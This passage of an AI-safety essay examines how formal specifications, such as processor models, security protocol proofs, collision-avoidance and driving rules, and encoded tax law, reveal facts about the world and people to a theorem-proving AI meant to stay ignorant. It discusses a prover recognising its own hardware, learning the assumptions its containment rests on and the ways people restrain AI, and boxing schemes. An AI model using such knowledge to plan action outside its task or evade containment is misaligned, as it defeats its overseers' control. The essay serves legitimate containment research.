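Sail is a language for describing exactly what each processor instruction does. Software can turn a Sail model into an emulator or into definitions for proof assistants. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* describes a Sail model of RISC-V, an openly published instruction set (the list of commands that a family of processors understands). The model can be translated for Lean, among other proof assistants, so a prover that works in Lean could receive it directly.

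*ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) presents a public Arm model of about 23,000 lines, with 1,479 functions and 245 registers (the small stores inside a processor), and a RISC-V model of about 5,000 lines. Later that year, Sewell's *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (2019) reported a fuller Arm model of 125,000 lines, complete enough to boot Linux. The Sail project now offers complete models up to Armv9.4-A, translated automatically from Arm's internal reference.

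A single instruction already contains a surprising amount. Take the RISC-V command that adds a constant to the number in a register. It occupies 32 bits:

$$\underbrace{12}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{5}_{\text{source}}+\underbrace{3}_{\text{operation}}+\underbrace{5}_{\text{destination}}+\underbrace{7}_{\text{group}}=32$$

In a hardware specification, the result of an addition must fit in a register of 32 or 64 bits. On a 64-bit machine, adding 1 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 gives 0, so x + 1 is not always greater than x. Pure mathematicians also use arithmetic that wraps around, but they have no special reason to prefer these two sizes. Someone who repeatedly uses sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits probably stores numbers in physical parts with two states each, and has a limited supply of those parts.

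The format also suggests that space is scarce. The constant has only 12 bits, so it must lie between −2,048 and 2,047, and larger numbers need extra instructions. RISC-V's extension for compressed instructions also gives common instructions a second, shorter form. These short forms add nothing mathematically, so the designers must have cared how much room a program takes up.

Addition has the three-bit operation code 000, bitwise "and" has 111, and four other operations use four of the remaining six codes. Six operations can be given different three-bit codes in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways, and most would have worked about equally well. A newcomer can therefore learn almost nothing about the world from the choice, but anyone who has read the RISC-V manual could recognise the instruction set from a few such lines.

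Users could avoid most of this by describing only the instructions they need. Many research groups write such small models by hand, which Armstrong and colleagues consider wasteful because each group repeats the others' work. These models disclose less, but writing them by hand makes mistakes more likely. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a model with 131 machine-checked lemmas about individual instructions, but official test suites were still essential for catching places where people had misread the manual.

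It is also hard to cut a small piece out of the Arm model. Even the addition instruction reads and writes registers through auxiliary functions that check permissions and select the right register for the current privilege level. Armstrong and colleagues counted an average of about 800 calls to auxiliary functions per instruction during a Linux boot. A user who wanted to disclose only addition would have to rewrite the instruction first.

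### Other processors, outside devices and distrustful users

A processor model is harder to mistake for pure mathematics once it includes the rules for several processors that share a memory. A model of one processor running one program could be read as an unusually detailed piece of mathematics.

Suppose two memory cells, x and y, both contain 0. One processor writes 1 to x and then reads y, while the other writes 1 to y and then reads x. If their steps happen one at a time, at least one processor must read a 1, because the later of the two reads comes after both writes. The RISC-V memory rules still allow both to read 0. A processor may hold back its own write and go on to read, because waiting for the write to reach shared memory would slow it down. The rule is evidence that signals take time to travel and that people accept a good deal of confusion in exchange for speed.

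A reader can still learn little about any particular chip from the rule. According to RISC-V International, researchers ran about 7,000 small test programs of this kind on one RISC-V board and saw only the one-at-a-time behaviour. The model describes everything a RISC-V processor is allowed to do, which is more than this board did. A theorem about a single processor can also leave out memory ordering. The seL4 proofs, for example, do not cover its multicore version.

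Interrupts are evidence that something exists outside the program. An interrupt makes the processor stop its current work and run other code, and it can arrive between any two instructions without any cause in the program. To boot Linux on their Arm model, Armstrong and colleagues had to add descriptions of timers, an interrupt controller and a device for exchanging text. A timer implies that time passes independently of the program's steps, and the text device implies something to exchange text with. For RISC-V, they kept the locations of such devices out of the main model, and *A guide to reading the specification* still treats the memory map as not strictly part of it. A user can therefore give the AI the instructions without the list of devices.

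Privilege levels come closer to revealing facts about people. RISC-V has three modes: machine, supervisor and user. One of its instructions returns from supervisor code to whatever was running before. The processor always blocks this instruction in user mode, sometimes blocks it in supervisor mode and allows it in machine mode. It is odd to build a machine that can do something and then block it depending on the mode. One explanation is that the programs belong to people who don't trust one another, but the designers might equally have wanted to stop mistakes from spreading.

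The seL4 theorems help decide between these explanations. The seL4 project has proved integrity (an application cannot change data without permission), availability (it cannot interfere with other applications' resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn their information without permission). Integrity and availability would be useful even if every programmer were friendly, because friendly programmers make mistakes. Confidentiality is harder to explain that way, because a program that reads data by accident and changes nothing does no harm unless somebody would use the information against its owner.

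The RISC-V model also contains two families of encryption instructions. One supports ciphers standardised by NIST, the American standards agency, and the other supports ShangMi, a set of Chinese standards. Both include a block cipher and a function for computing digital fingerprints. Even without the names, a reader could notice that the designers had done the extra work of supporting two complete sets of tools for the same jobs. This would suggest at least two large groups of customers, neither willing to rely on the other's ciphers.

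By contrast, the rules about timing do not appear in the model. RISC-V has an extension that requires certain instructions to take the same time whatever data they process, so that nobody can infer the data from the delay. The project lists the extension with the remark "no impact on model", because the model does not represent how long an instruction takes.

### The prover's own machine

The most sensitive hardware specification is one that describes the computer the prover runs on. Even a mathematics-only prover may have some record of its own operation, such as how large its numbers get before they wrap around, how many searches it can run at once, or when it runs out of memory. If a specification describes a machine with the same limits, the prover could in principle match it to that record and infer that the formulas describe its own situation, without anyone telling it what they were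 about.

This is worse than learning the layout of another processor, because the prover affects the world only through this machine, and the proof checker may well run on the same kind of hardware.

The assumptions in K are a particular concern because they mark the parts of the system that people rely on but have not proved correct. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since it finished that proof in 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. Giving a system a list of the assumptions its containment depends on would be unwise, even if the system is unlikely to be able to use it.

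The obvious precaution is to run the prover on one type of processor and have it reason only about others. This helps conceal details like operation codes, but mainstream processors share many features, including word sizes, privilege levels and interrupts. The precaution also prevents the prover from verifying that the proof checker works correctly down to its machine code, which is one of the proofs a cautious user would most want. People could produce that proof with conventional tools, or with a different prover on different hardware.

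### The saboteur on the network

Protocol specifications are usually much shorter than processor models, but they contain more about people. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and a proof that it is secure needs assumptions about who might attack it. The standard assumptions come from *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). Its "saboteur" can obtain any message that passes through the network, but he cannot break the encryption. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start conversations with others and receive messages from them. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had already described a saboteur who impersonates other users and exploits their replies.

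Dolev and Yao show how much damage a saboteur can still do. Every user X has a public function E_X, which anyone can use to encrypt a message for X, and a private function D_X that undoes it. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message M as E_B(M), with both their names unencrypted, and Bob confirms receipt by sending back E_A(M). The saboteur, Z, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob follows the rules, decrypts the message and returns E_Z(M), which Z can read.

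The protocol becomes secure if the users put the sender's name inside the encrypted part, since Z cannot change it there. Adding another layer of encryption to this version makes it insecure again. Z can then send Alice her own encrypted messages in new conversations, and she strips off the layers one by one as she replies.

All of this has a purely algebraic form. A function and its inverse cancel, so E_X D_X = D_X E_X = 1, and the attack on the first protocol amounts to the equation

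$$D_Z\,E_Z\,D_B\,E_B = 1.$$

In the string D_Z E_Z D_B E_B, read from right to left, Alice encrypts for Bob, Bob decrypts, Bob encrypts for Z, and Z decrypts. Dolev and Yao define a protocol of this simple type as secure if Z cannot cancel all the symbols using the strings available to him. A prover could decide whether a protocol is secure without knowing that Z is a person or that he means harm. It would need only the rule that D_Z can be used freely while D_A and D_B are restricted. An algebraist might set the same exercise for fun, so a specification this small reveals little about the world.

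### TLS 1.3, clause by clause

Real protocols need far more detail. TLS is the protocol that protects most connections on the web. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) examined a near-final draft of its new version with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. The protocol has two roles, client and server, which exchange messages to agree on temporary session keys and then use those keys to encrypt the rest of the conversation. In the model, a basic opening exchange alone can involve up to 21 rules.

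The draft claims eight security properties, and Cremers and colleagues modelled six of them. The six require that both sides end up with the same session keys, that nobody else knows those keys, and that each session gets different ones. Each side must be able to confirm who the other is, if the protocol requires proof. Past sessions must stay secret even if a long-term key leaks later. An attacker who steals a user's long-term key must not be able to use it to pose as somebody else to that user.

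Their attacker is stronger than the 1983 saboteur because he can also steal keys. The main secrecy theorem therefore has a list of exceptions. If a party sets up a session key at time i with a peer whose identity it has confirmed, the attacker never learns the key, provided that:

- he did not obtain the peer's long-term signing key before time i;
- he did not obtain, before time i, any of the random secrets that either party generates for key exchange;
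- he never obtains a pre-shared key of either party, meaning a key that the two sides already had from an earlier session or from some other source.

The first proviso implies that keys get stolen. It also distinguishes thefts before time i from later ones, which would be a strange distinction unless somebody might record encrypted messages today and steal a key next year. The third proviso has no time limit because TLS has a mode that relies on a pre-shared key alone and does not protect old messages if that key leaks. Cremers and colleagues note that this mode may appeal to low-power environments. A reader who wondered why anyone would accept the weaker guarantee might conclude that calculation uses energy and that some participants have little to spare.

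The server also ordinarily has to prove its identity, while the client does not. This asymmetry would suit a society in which many strangers deal with a few well-known institutions, but a prover would need other information to prefer this explanation. The model's symbols are more explicit. One constant contains the words "TLS13", "server" and "Certificate", so a reader with any knowledge of the internet would not need to infer anything.

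Cremers and colleagues found that the six properties hold, with one qualification about identity. A server can ask a client to identify itself, reject the client's certificate and continue the connection without telling the client, which may then assume that the server has accepted it. In their example, the server keeps data from identified clients in a secure database and all other data in an insecure log, so the client could send sensitive data that ends up in the log. The group responsible for TLS decided not to change this behaviour. To detect the mismatch, Cremers and colleagues had to add a variable for each side's beliefs about the connection, which gave the prover a simple model of two parties with different beliefs.

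The model omitted too much to prove two properties. One of them, protection against an attacker who forces both sides to use an older, weaker version of TLS, would require modeling the older versions. A prover that also received those models would learn that people keep using flawed technology for years after a replacement exists.

### Why secrecy implies a conflict

*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* observes that if a protocol has a security purpose, there must be an adversary against whom it is secure. If everyone on a network wanted the same outcomes, nobody would mind who read a message and nobody would gain by posing as someone else, so a theorem about secrecy or authentication would have no use.

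Noise cannot explain theorems about secrecy and authentication. Engineers protect messages against random errors by adding check digits or sending the message twice. Hiding the contents does nothing to prevent errors, and proving who sent a message helps little if the only danger is a bad connection. So a specification that combines secrecy with authentication, rather than only correcting errors, is strong evidence that the world contains parties with conflicting interests.

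Voting protocols reveal more about the conflict. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2009), in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols*, study three properties of increasing strength. The weakest is vote-privacy, which compares two elections in which a pair of voters, A and B, have swapped their votes:

$$\text{Election}(A{:}\,x,\;B{:}\,y)\;\approx\;\text{Election}(A{:}\,y,\;B{:}\,x)$$

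The symbol ≈ means that no observer can tell the two apart. B has to be there because the totals must stay the same. If A alone changed her vote, the published result could give her away. The definition therefore takes for granted that results are public and that every vote counts equally. (Where some votes weigh more than others, as at a shareholders' meeting, a swap can change the result and the definition no longer works.)

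The next property, receipt-freeness, protects A even if she cooperates. If she hands over everything she has after the election as evidence of how she voted, it must still not convince anyone. For the strongest property, coercion-resistance, *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting*, by Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, assumes that she cooperates with the coercer interactively during the vote itself. Working out the definitions also revealed a new trick. Their *Receipt-freeness* describes a coercer who gives the voter a meaningless message to use, to test whether she is loyal.

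A reader of these formulas could learn that people make choices others want to control, that some people can be bribed or threatened, and that those who give orders check whether they are obeyed. Proving the stronger properties also means finding a successful deception, or establishing that one exists, because the usual definitions require that the voter can appear to obey the coercer while voting as she likes. The deception fools only a formal observer, with no psychology involved, but this is still a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and it concerns the kind of behaviour that the ignorance rationale is supposed to keep out.

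### How large AI-assisted proofs have become

The number of such specifications a prover receives will depend partly on how much work the proofs take. The TLS analysis took about three months, most of which people spent writing intermediate lemmas to guide the software. Even without modern AI, the model needed 10 gigabytes of memory just to load, and one automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long.

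AI has since become much better at supplying that guidance. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that when people write both a program and its specification, AI systems now prove that the program meets the specification in 96 per cent of cases, up from 68 per cent a year before. When people write only the specification and the AI must produce both the program and the proof, the success rates are 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Rust and 27 in Lean, all languages in which programmers can write verified code. He adds that his group and its partners are verifying the messaging app Signal.

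These percentages measure how many tasks were completed, not how long the proofs are, so they don't show that AI can verify a whole operating system. Tegmark also credits the progress to large language models, which were trained on detailed text about computers and people, so his figures can't show whether a prover without that training would do as well. Still, they suggest that human effort will limit verification less and less. Users who can get proofs with little effort have less reason to write small models by hand and more reason to submit entire systems, such as a messaging app, which involves both cryptography and distrustful users.

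### Are these facts too generic to matter?

The table brings together the examples from hardware and protocols.

| Specification element | Fact disclosed | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic that wraps around at 2³² or 2⁶⁴ | Numbers occupy stores of fixed size. | True of almost any computer |
| A second, shorter form for common instructions | Programs take up room that somebody wants to save. | True of most computers |
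| Operation codes such as 000 for addition | Which instruction set this is | Very specific, but only to a reader who knows the instruction set |
| Relaxed memory ordering | Several processors share a memory, and speed matters. | Common, though the exact rules point to one family |
| Timer interrupts and a text device | Time passes outside the program, and something out there exchanges text with it. | True of most computers |
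| At most one flipped bit per word | The surroundings are noisy. | The rate depends on the hardware and where it is |
| Confidentiality between applications | Users of one machine have secrets from one another. | True of any society with rivals and shared computers |
| Two sets of ciphers for the same jobs | Two large groups follow separate standards. | Particular to our history |
| Theorems that allow for stolen keys | Thieves take secrets, sometimes long after their first use. | Common wherever people use encryption |
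| Coercion-resistance | People vote, and others try to control how. | Limited to societies with elections and intimidation |

Much of the right-hand column is unremarkable, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why any of it matters. In any civilisation with computers, memory would be limited and rivals would want each other's secrets, so a prover that learned these things would still know almost nothing about ours.

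The sceptic is right about the dangers that depend on understanding people, since a processor description contains very little about how people reason or what they value. Coercion-resistance is the exception in the table.

Generic facts about computers matter most for plans to act outside the task. Once a prover learns that machines do calculations, that they have limited memory and that it might be running on one, it has a reason to want something outside mathematics, if it wants anything at all. It doesn't need to know which civilisation built the machines. It would still need a way to get them, so this knowledge alone doesn't make it dangerous, but it is no longer too ignorant to begin forming such a plan.

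The facts in a specification also reveal more together than they do separately. Many possible worlds have computers with 64-bit words, and many have networks with attackers on them, but fewer also have two rival sets of ciphers and elections in which voters face threats. Arbitrary details narrow the possibilities much further for a reader who can recognise them. The decision to give a prover the full Arm model therefore depends heavily on what the prover has already learned. A prover that has seen a processor manual could probably name the manufacturer, while for one trained only on mathematics the model would be a long and peculiar pattern.

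## Reading models of environments and human requirements for what they reveal

Engineers design every part of a processor, so a formal model of one mostly records their decisions. Models of an aircraft's surroundings or a driver's duties must also record things nobody designed, such as how quickly people react and what injures them. A user can read these models the same way they would read a processor model.

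### Two aircraft and a pilot

ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots when they are about to collide with another aircraft. It has 16 advisories, all concerning height, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The requirement is that no other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes this zone as a puck around the aircraft.

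The physics fits on one line. Let r be the horizontal distance between the two aircraft and r_v the speed at which they close it. Let h be the other aircraft's height relative to one's own, v one's own climb rate relative to the other, and a one's vertical acceleration. With a prime for "rate of change",

$$r' = -r_v, \qquad h' = -v, \qquad v' = a.$$

These equations would fit almost any two things that approach each other, so they reveal very little.

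The assumptions about the pilot reveal more. For 12 of the 16 advisories, the ACAS X specification assumes the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity) or more. For the other four, which strengthen an earlier advisory, it assumes 3 seconds and a third of g.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of g is about 8.05 feet per second squared, so after the delay the aircraft needs 3.11 seconds to reach that speed and gains 39 feet while doing so. It gains the remaining 61 feet in another 2.45 seconds. The advice therefore has to come

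$$5 + 3.11 + 2.45 \approx 10.6 \text{ seconds}$$

before the aircraft would be within 500 feet of each other. Nearly half of that time is waiting for the pilot.

The equations of motion don't explain the 5 seconds. Engineers would hardly accept such a delay from a machine, so a reader could guess that something slow has to notice the advice, understand it and act. The drop to 3 seconds supports this guess, since a person who has already heard one warning is paying attention. The modest acceleration is harder to interpret. The model has a separate constant for the aircraft's maximum acceleration, so perhaps whoever is in control is cautious, or something on board can't withstand harder acceleration. Either way, these few numbers are already a small human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

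### What the ACAS X proofs needed

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published proofs about ACAS X in 2015. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their first theorem, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$(init \wedge L) \rightarrow [((advisory;\, ?L \,\cup\, skip);\; acc;\; motion)^*]\; nocol.$$

L means that the current advisory is safe to follow indefinitely. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means that the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if the encounter starts safely, the two aircraft never collide.

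None of the numbers above appears in this theorem. The acceleration, for instance, is a symbol, and *init* contains little more than a basic fact about the advisory and the condition that some constants are not negative. A prover given the theorem would learn that something accelerates at no less than a certain rate, but not what the rate is. The authors used symbols so that their results would carry over to new versions of ACAS X. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took people hundreds of hours.

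Numbers are needed again to check whether the real system is safe. ACAS X gets its advice from a table that divides possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, and Cleaveland and colleagues consider a direct proof infeasible because it would involve at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues instead compared the advice from one version of the system with the regions they had proved safe, and found encounters where the two conflicted. An AI asked to find such counterexamples would need the table as well as the figures for pilots.

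The table also contains evidence of what people want. To calculate it, the engineers scored every outcome, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an advisory, since needless alerts distract pilots. A reader who could reverse the calculation could estimate how many false alarms people will accept to avoid one near-collision.

The early proofs assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, which is a strong claim about its pilot. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though an older system had given both crews instructions. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit c. They need the limit because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

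The new assumption is weaker, so a reader can learn less from it about how pilots fly. But the formula now has two players, and the first must choose an acceleration without knowing what the second will choose. A reader could conclude that the world contains at least two decision-makers who cannot know each other's intentions.

### The largest specification anyone has proposed

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip powerful AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a proof. This would need a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. In the notation of K, S ⊢ R, the world model is K, the AI system or its output is S, and the safety specification is R. A model of two aircraft can ignore almost everything else in the world, but the paper's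 definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to safety.

They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 uses a simulator that an AI has learned and nobody can inspect.
- Levels 2 and 3 use models of cause and effect, which people test against known science at level 2 and audit in full at level 3.
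- Level 4 uses models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 again has no world model, because the safety specification holds in every possible world.

Level 5 would suit an ignorant prover perfectly because K is empty, but it can only cover requirements that follow from the machine's design alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for parts such as sensors and rule out that degree of rigour for social phenomena.

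Their paper also contains a version of the ignorance rationale. For verification, they suggest training an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science. It would have no significant knowledge of the rest of the world, which would limit its potential for seeking power. But after training, when the agent starts work on a safety proof, someone has to give it the world model, and the paper's own examples show how much that model could contain.

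| Task | What the world model describes | What a reader could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Other road users, weather, time of day, people's preferences and objectives | People travel at night and in the rain, and want different things from a journey. |
| Helping in a household | Varied layouts of homes, varied chores, limits on the robot | People live in separate homes, and some need help there. |
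| Diagnosing disease | The human body and the environmental causes of illness | What keeps people alive and what makes them ill |
| Running a data centre | Shared machines, customers kept apart, secured hardware | Programs run on machines that belong to someone, who decides which programs may use them. |

The last row raises the most concern about an AI planning to act outside its task. Its safety specification includes legal limits on computing and the exclusion of unauthorised programs. Elsewhere Dalrymple and colleagues propose proofs that AI hardware works only in certain places, for a limited time, or subject to a remote off-switch. They count these among the easier projects because the specifications needn't be complex, but even a short specification can be sensitive. A prover that received such a task would have a formal description of how people restrain systems like it. The same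 list includes a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and the formulas for it would have to distinguish dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

### Would the laws of physics be enough?

One way to keep K impersonal might be to fill it with physics and let the prover derive the rest. How feasible this is depends partly on who is right in a dispute between Andrew Dickson, a critic of proofs as a route to AI safety, and Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

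Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that the fundamental rules are complete for everyday purposes, because general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics together describe everything in ordinary human experience. He adds that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, linked to those laws by experiment and argument, and researchers are already writing some of these models in Lean.

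Other people joined in and argued about the freezing of water. One said that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point from the known laws. Another answered that someone who knew only those laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not in practice predict how it freezes under pressure. Scientists get from particles to ice by checking their approximations against observations at many levels. On this view, K would need measurements of water, steel and everything else the proof involves, and measured constants are much more distinctive than general laws.

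The critics seem right about what is practical today, but the outcome of this dispute affects the AI's ignorance less than one might expect. Even if Omohundro is right, a complete set of physical laws would leave out most of what a safety proof needs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is poisonous to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Physical laws allow countless kinds of living things, so a user who wants a theorem about poison has to describe human cells to the AI.

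A broad requirement such as "do no harm" makes K grow even faster. Another participant in the dispute imagined proving that a program will never, through a series of innocent-looking requests, trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would require that server's code, and likewise a description of everything else the program might damage.

Omohundro's goal is narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks by designing it so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break it. For software and hardware, K would then resemble the specifications in the previous section. But he also wants "social mechanisms" that resist manipulation. To prove that a voting procedure or a market has this property, someone would have to state formally which interactions manipulate people. Under the ignorance rationale, it is hard to think of a worse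 formula to show a prover.

### Describing people by their limits

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could write a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, and observe that such a model would itself be a generally intelligent AI. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. In the ACAS X game, for example, the second pilot may choose any acceleration up to c.

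This approach also helps with secrecy. If K contained only the assumption that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, a reader would learn only how fast people can move, and nothing about how they think.

But such a model also allows a pedestrian to leap in front of the car at the last moment, so no car could pass anyone at normal speed and satisfy R. To make R provable, the engineers have to exclude some behaviour. They might assume that adults on a pavement rarely step off it without slowing down, or that drivers stop at red lights. Each exclusion is a fact about how people behave, and the more useful the system is meant to be in a crowded place, the more of these facts the proof will need.

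### What the British programme is modelling now

The most prominent attempt to build such models is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with very broad ambitions. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) predicted that people would eventually build auditable models of all the "physical phenomena and social affordances" that underpin human flourishing. A specification that broad would reveal almost everything about the world to a prover.

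The programme has since narrowed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced in November 2025 that it would concentrate on tools for modelling and proof, and no longer invest in specialised AI to use them, because general AI systems had advanced faster than expected. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, records that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools and that applications would start with cybersecurity. According to a mid-2026 edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes.

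The programme runs until the end of 2027. Since 4 September 2026, it has invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", according to the current edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its near-term specifications will therefore mostly describe programs and attackers, and they will go to general AI agents, which already know about both.

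Some of its earlier projects went further into human affairs. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann still lists vaccine supply, medical triage, clinical trials and epidemics among possible applications. A specification for triage has to determine which patients get treatment first, so its formulas would show how people weigh one patient's need against another's.

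Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. The programme has a separate strand of work on eliciting those choices from the people they affect. In one of the thesis's examples, a specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That limit would be a public estimate of how much danger people will accept for a benefit. If the limit is far lower for one harm than for another, a reader could also tell which harm people fear more.

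### How far behind should a car stay?

People have already written some formulas of this kind for self-driving cars. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical version of the duties of a careful driver. Its best-known formula gives the distance a car should keep from the one in front.

The formula comes from imagining a bad case. The front car, at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, goes on accelerating at rate a for a response time ρ (the Greek letter rho), and only then brakes, with deceleration b_min. To avoid a crash, the gap at the start must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

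$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it reacts, and the third is how far it travels while braking.

Invented but plausible values make the assumptions behind the formula easier to see. Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8.

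| Change to the assumptions | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.2 s instead of 1 s. | 65 m |
| The rear car brakes as hard as the front car, at 8 m/s². | 39 m |

The response time resembles the pilot's delay, although a computer may be driving. It is less clear why the rear car is assumed to brake at b_min, half as hard as the front car's b_max, when this more than doubles the required distance. Perhaps sudden braking hurts whoever is inside, a third car is following close behind, or some cars have poor brakes. A reader can't distinguish these explanations from the formula alone, but might be able to with several formulas about the same vehicles.

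The rule also places the duty to prevent a collision entirely on the car behind. Physics doesn't determine which car should have that duty, so someone has divided responsibility between the parties. This makes sense in a society that assigns blame and expects disputes about it afterwards.

Another rule is that right of way is given by other drivers, not taken. Formally, this requires an order of priority between routes and a condition that a car with priority must still brake for one that fails to yield. The condition would be unnecessary if everyone obeyed the order, so a reader could conclude that people break the rules they make, and that they would rather give up a right than be hit.

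Another rule covers places where the view is blocked. To apply it to a child behind a parked van, K needs an upper limit on how fast the child could come out. The car must then slow down by an amount that depends on this speed, which makes the journey longer. Together, these formulas describe soft, slow-moving bodies that people are anxious not to damage, among heavy machines that take a long time to stop.

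### A tax rule and the family behind it

Statutes cover families and money in far more detail than driving rules do. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for translating statutes into code. One of their worked examples is Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the profit people make when they sell their homes.

The main rule is simple. If someone has owned a home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale, the untaxed part of a profit G is

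$$E = \min(G, L),$$

where L is $250,000, or $500,000 for a married couple who file a joint return and meet some further conditions. Replace every name with a meaningless symbol, and what remains is a function with a threshold that doubles for certain pairs of objects. The statute's conditions and exceptions add far more detail.

| Provision in Section 121 | What a reader could recover |
|---|---|
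| The limit doubles for some pairs. | Two people can count as one unit, and this is common enough to need its own rule. |
| In such a pair, one member must have owned the home, but both must have lived in it. | Pairs tend to live together, even when the property belongs to one of them. |
| A surviving spouse can still use the higher limit for up to two years after the other's death. | People in a pair die at different times, and lawmakers make allowances for the one left behind. |
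| One year of living there can be enough for someone who becomes unable to care for themselves and moves to a licensed institution. | Bodies and minds can fail, and institutions then look after people. |
| A seller can normally use the rule only once every two years. | Some people would otherwise buy and sell homes repeatedly to avoid tax. |

A reader with only the symbols would need some help to get this far. Death, for example, would appear only as an event that happens at most once to each object and changes the rules for its partner. The amounts of money are even less informative by themselves, because Section 121 doesn't indicate what a dollar buys. But a whole tax code contains hundreds of amounts in the same unit, and their ratios would give a reader some idea of how much people earn and what they spend it on.

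Merigoux and colleagues also encoded French family benefits, which depend on the number and ages of the children and the household's income. These formulas show that young people depend on older ones for many years, and that the state pays part of the cost. A reader of both encodings could compare what the two countries support.

Catala lets programmers write a general rule and then attach exceptions, because statutes have that form. The exceptions may reveal the most. Some protect a person whom the general rule would treat harshly, and others stop somebody from exploiting it. The first kind shows what people care about, which matters if an AI's ignorance of that is supposed to make its failures milder. The second kind shows tricks that people have tried or that lawmakers expect them to try, and would give an AI many past examples of the overlooked loopholes that *Thoughts on Human Models*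 warns about.

This information is still coarse. Nobody could use Section 121 to flatter or blackmail a particular official, and the formulas do not describe how a person thinks from moment to moment. But they contain far more information about people than a processor model of the same length.

### When the problem is pure mathematics

A very cautious user could avoid problems about aircraft, cars and taxes and submit only pure mathematics. K would then be empty, but somebody would still have chosen the problem. As with the statement "if K and S, then R", that choice is informative even though the theorem is true in every possible world.

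Kumar and Garrabrant's remark about puzzles and their designers comes from a short passage on implicit human models. They write that even tasks that seem unrelated to people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". They also mention related research by Shah and colleagues on the idea that the state of the world already contains information about people's preferences.

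The forum post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quotes a demanding test that Dalrymple has proposed for avoiding the leak. Developers would have to train an AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where atoms obey different laws and octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI. By the reading method of the last two sections, such inputs contain no evidence about which of the two universes is real.

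The post combines this test with technical measures, such as removing the AI's access to clocks, networks and randomness, and concludes that the AI would have no chance of learning anything that people had not given it. In the discussion, one commenter brought up STEM AI as a plan that could use such a sandbox. Another replied that abstract problems in science and mathematics are very likely to convey some information about humanity, and that their "very format and range" would probably reveal both human technology and human psychology. The second commenter agreed that the arrangement would be much more secure than an ordinary one, and objected only to the claim that it would leak zero bits.

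The reply gave no examples, but they are easy to find:

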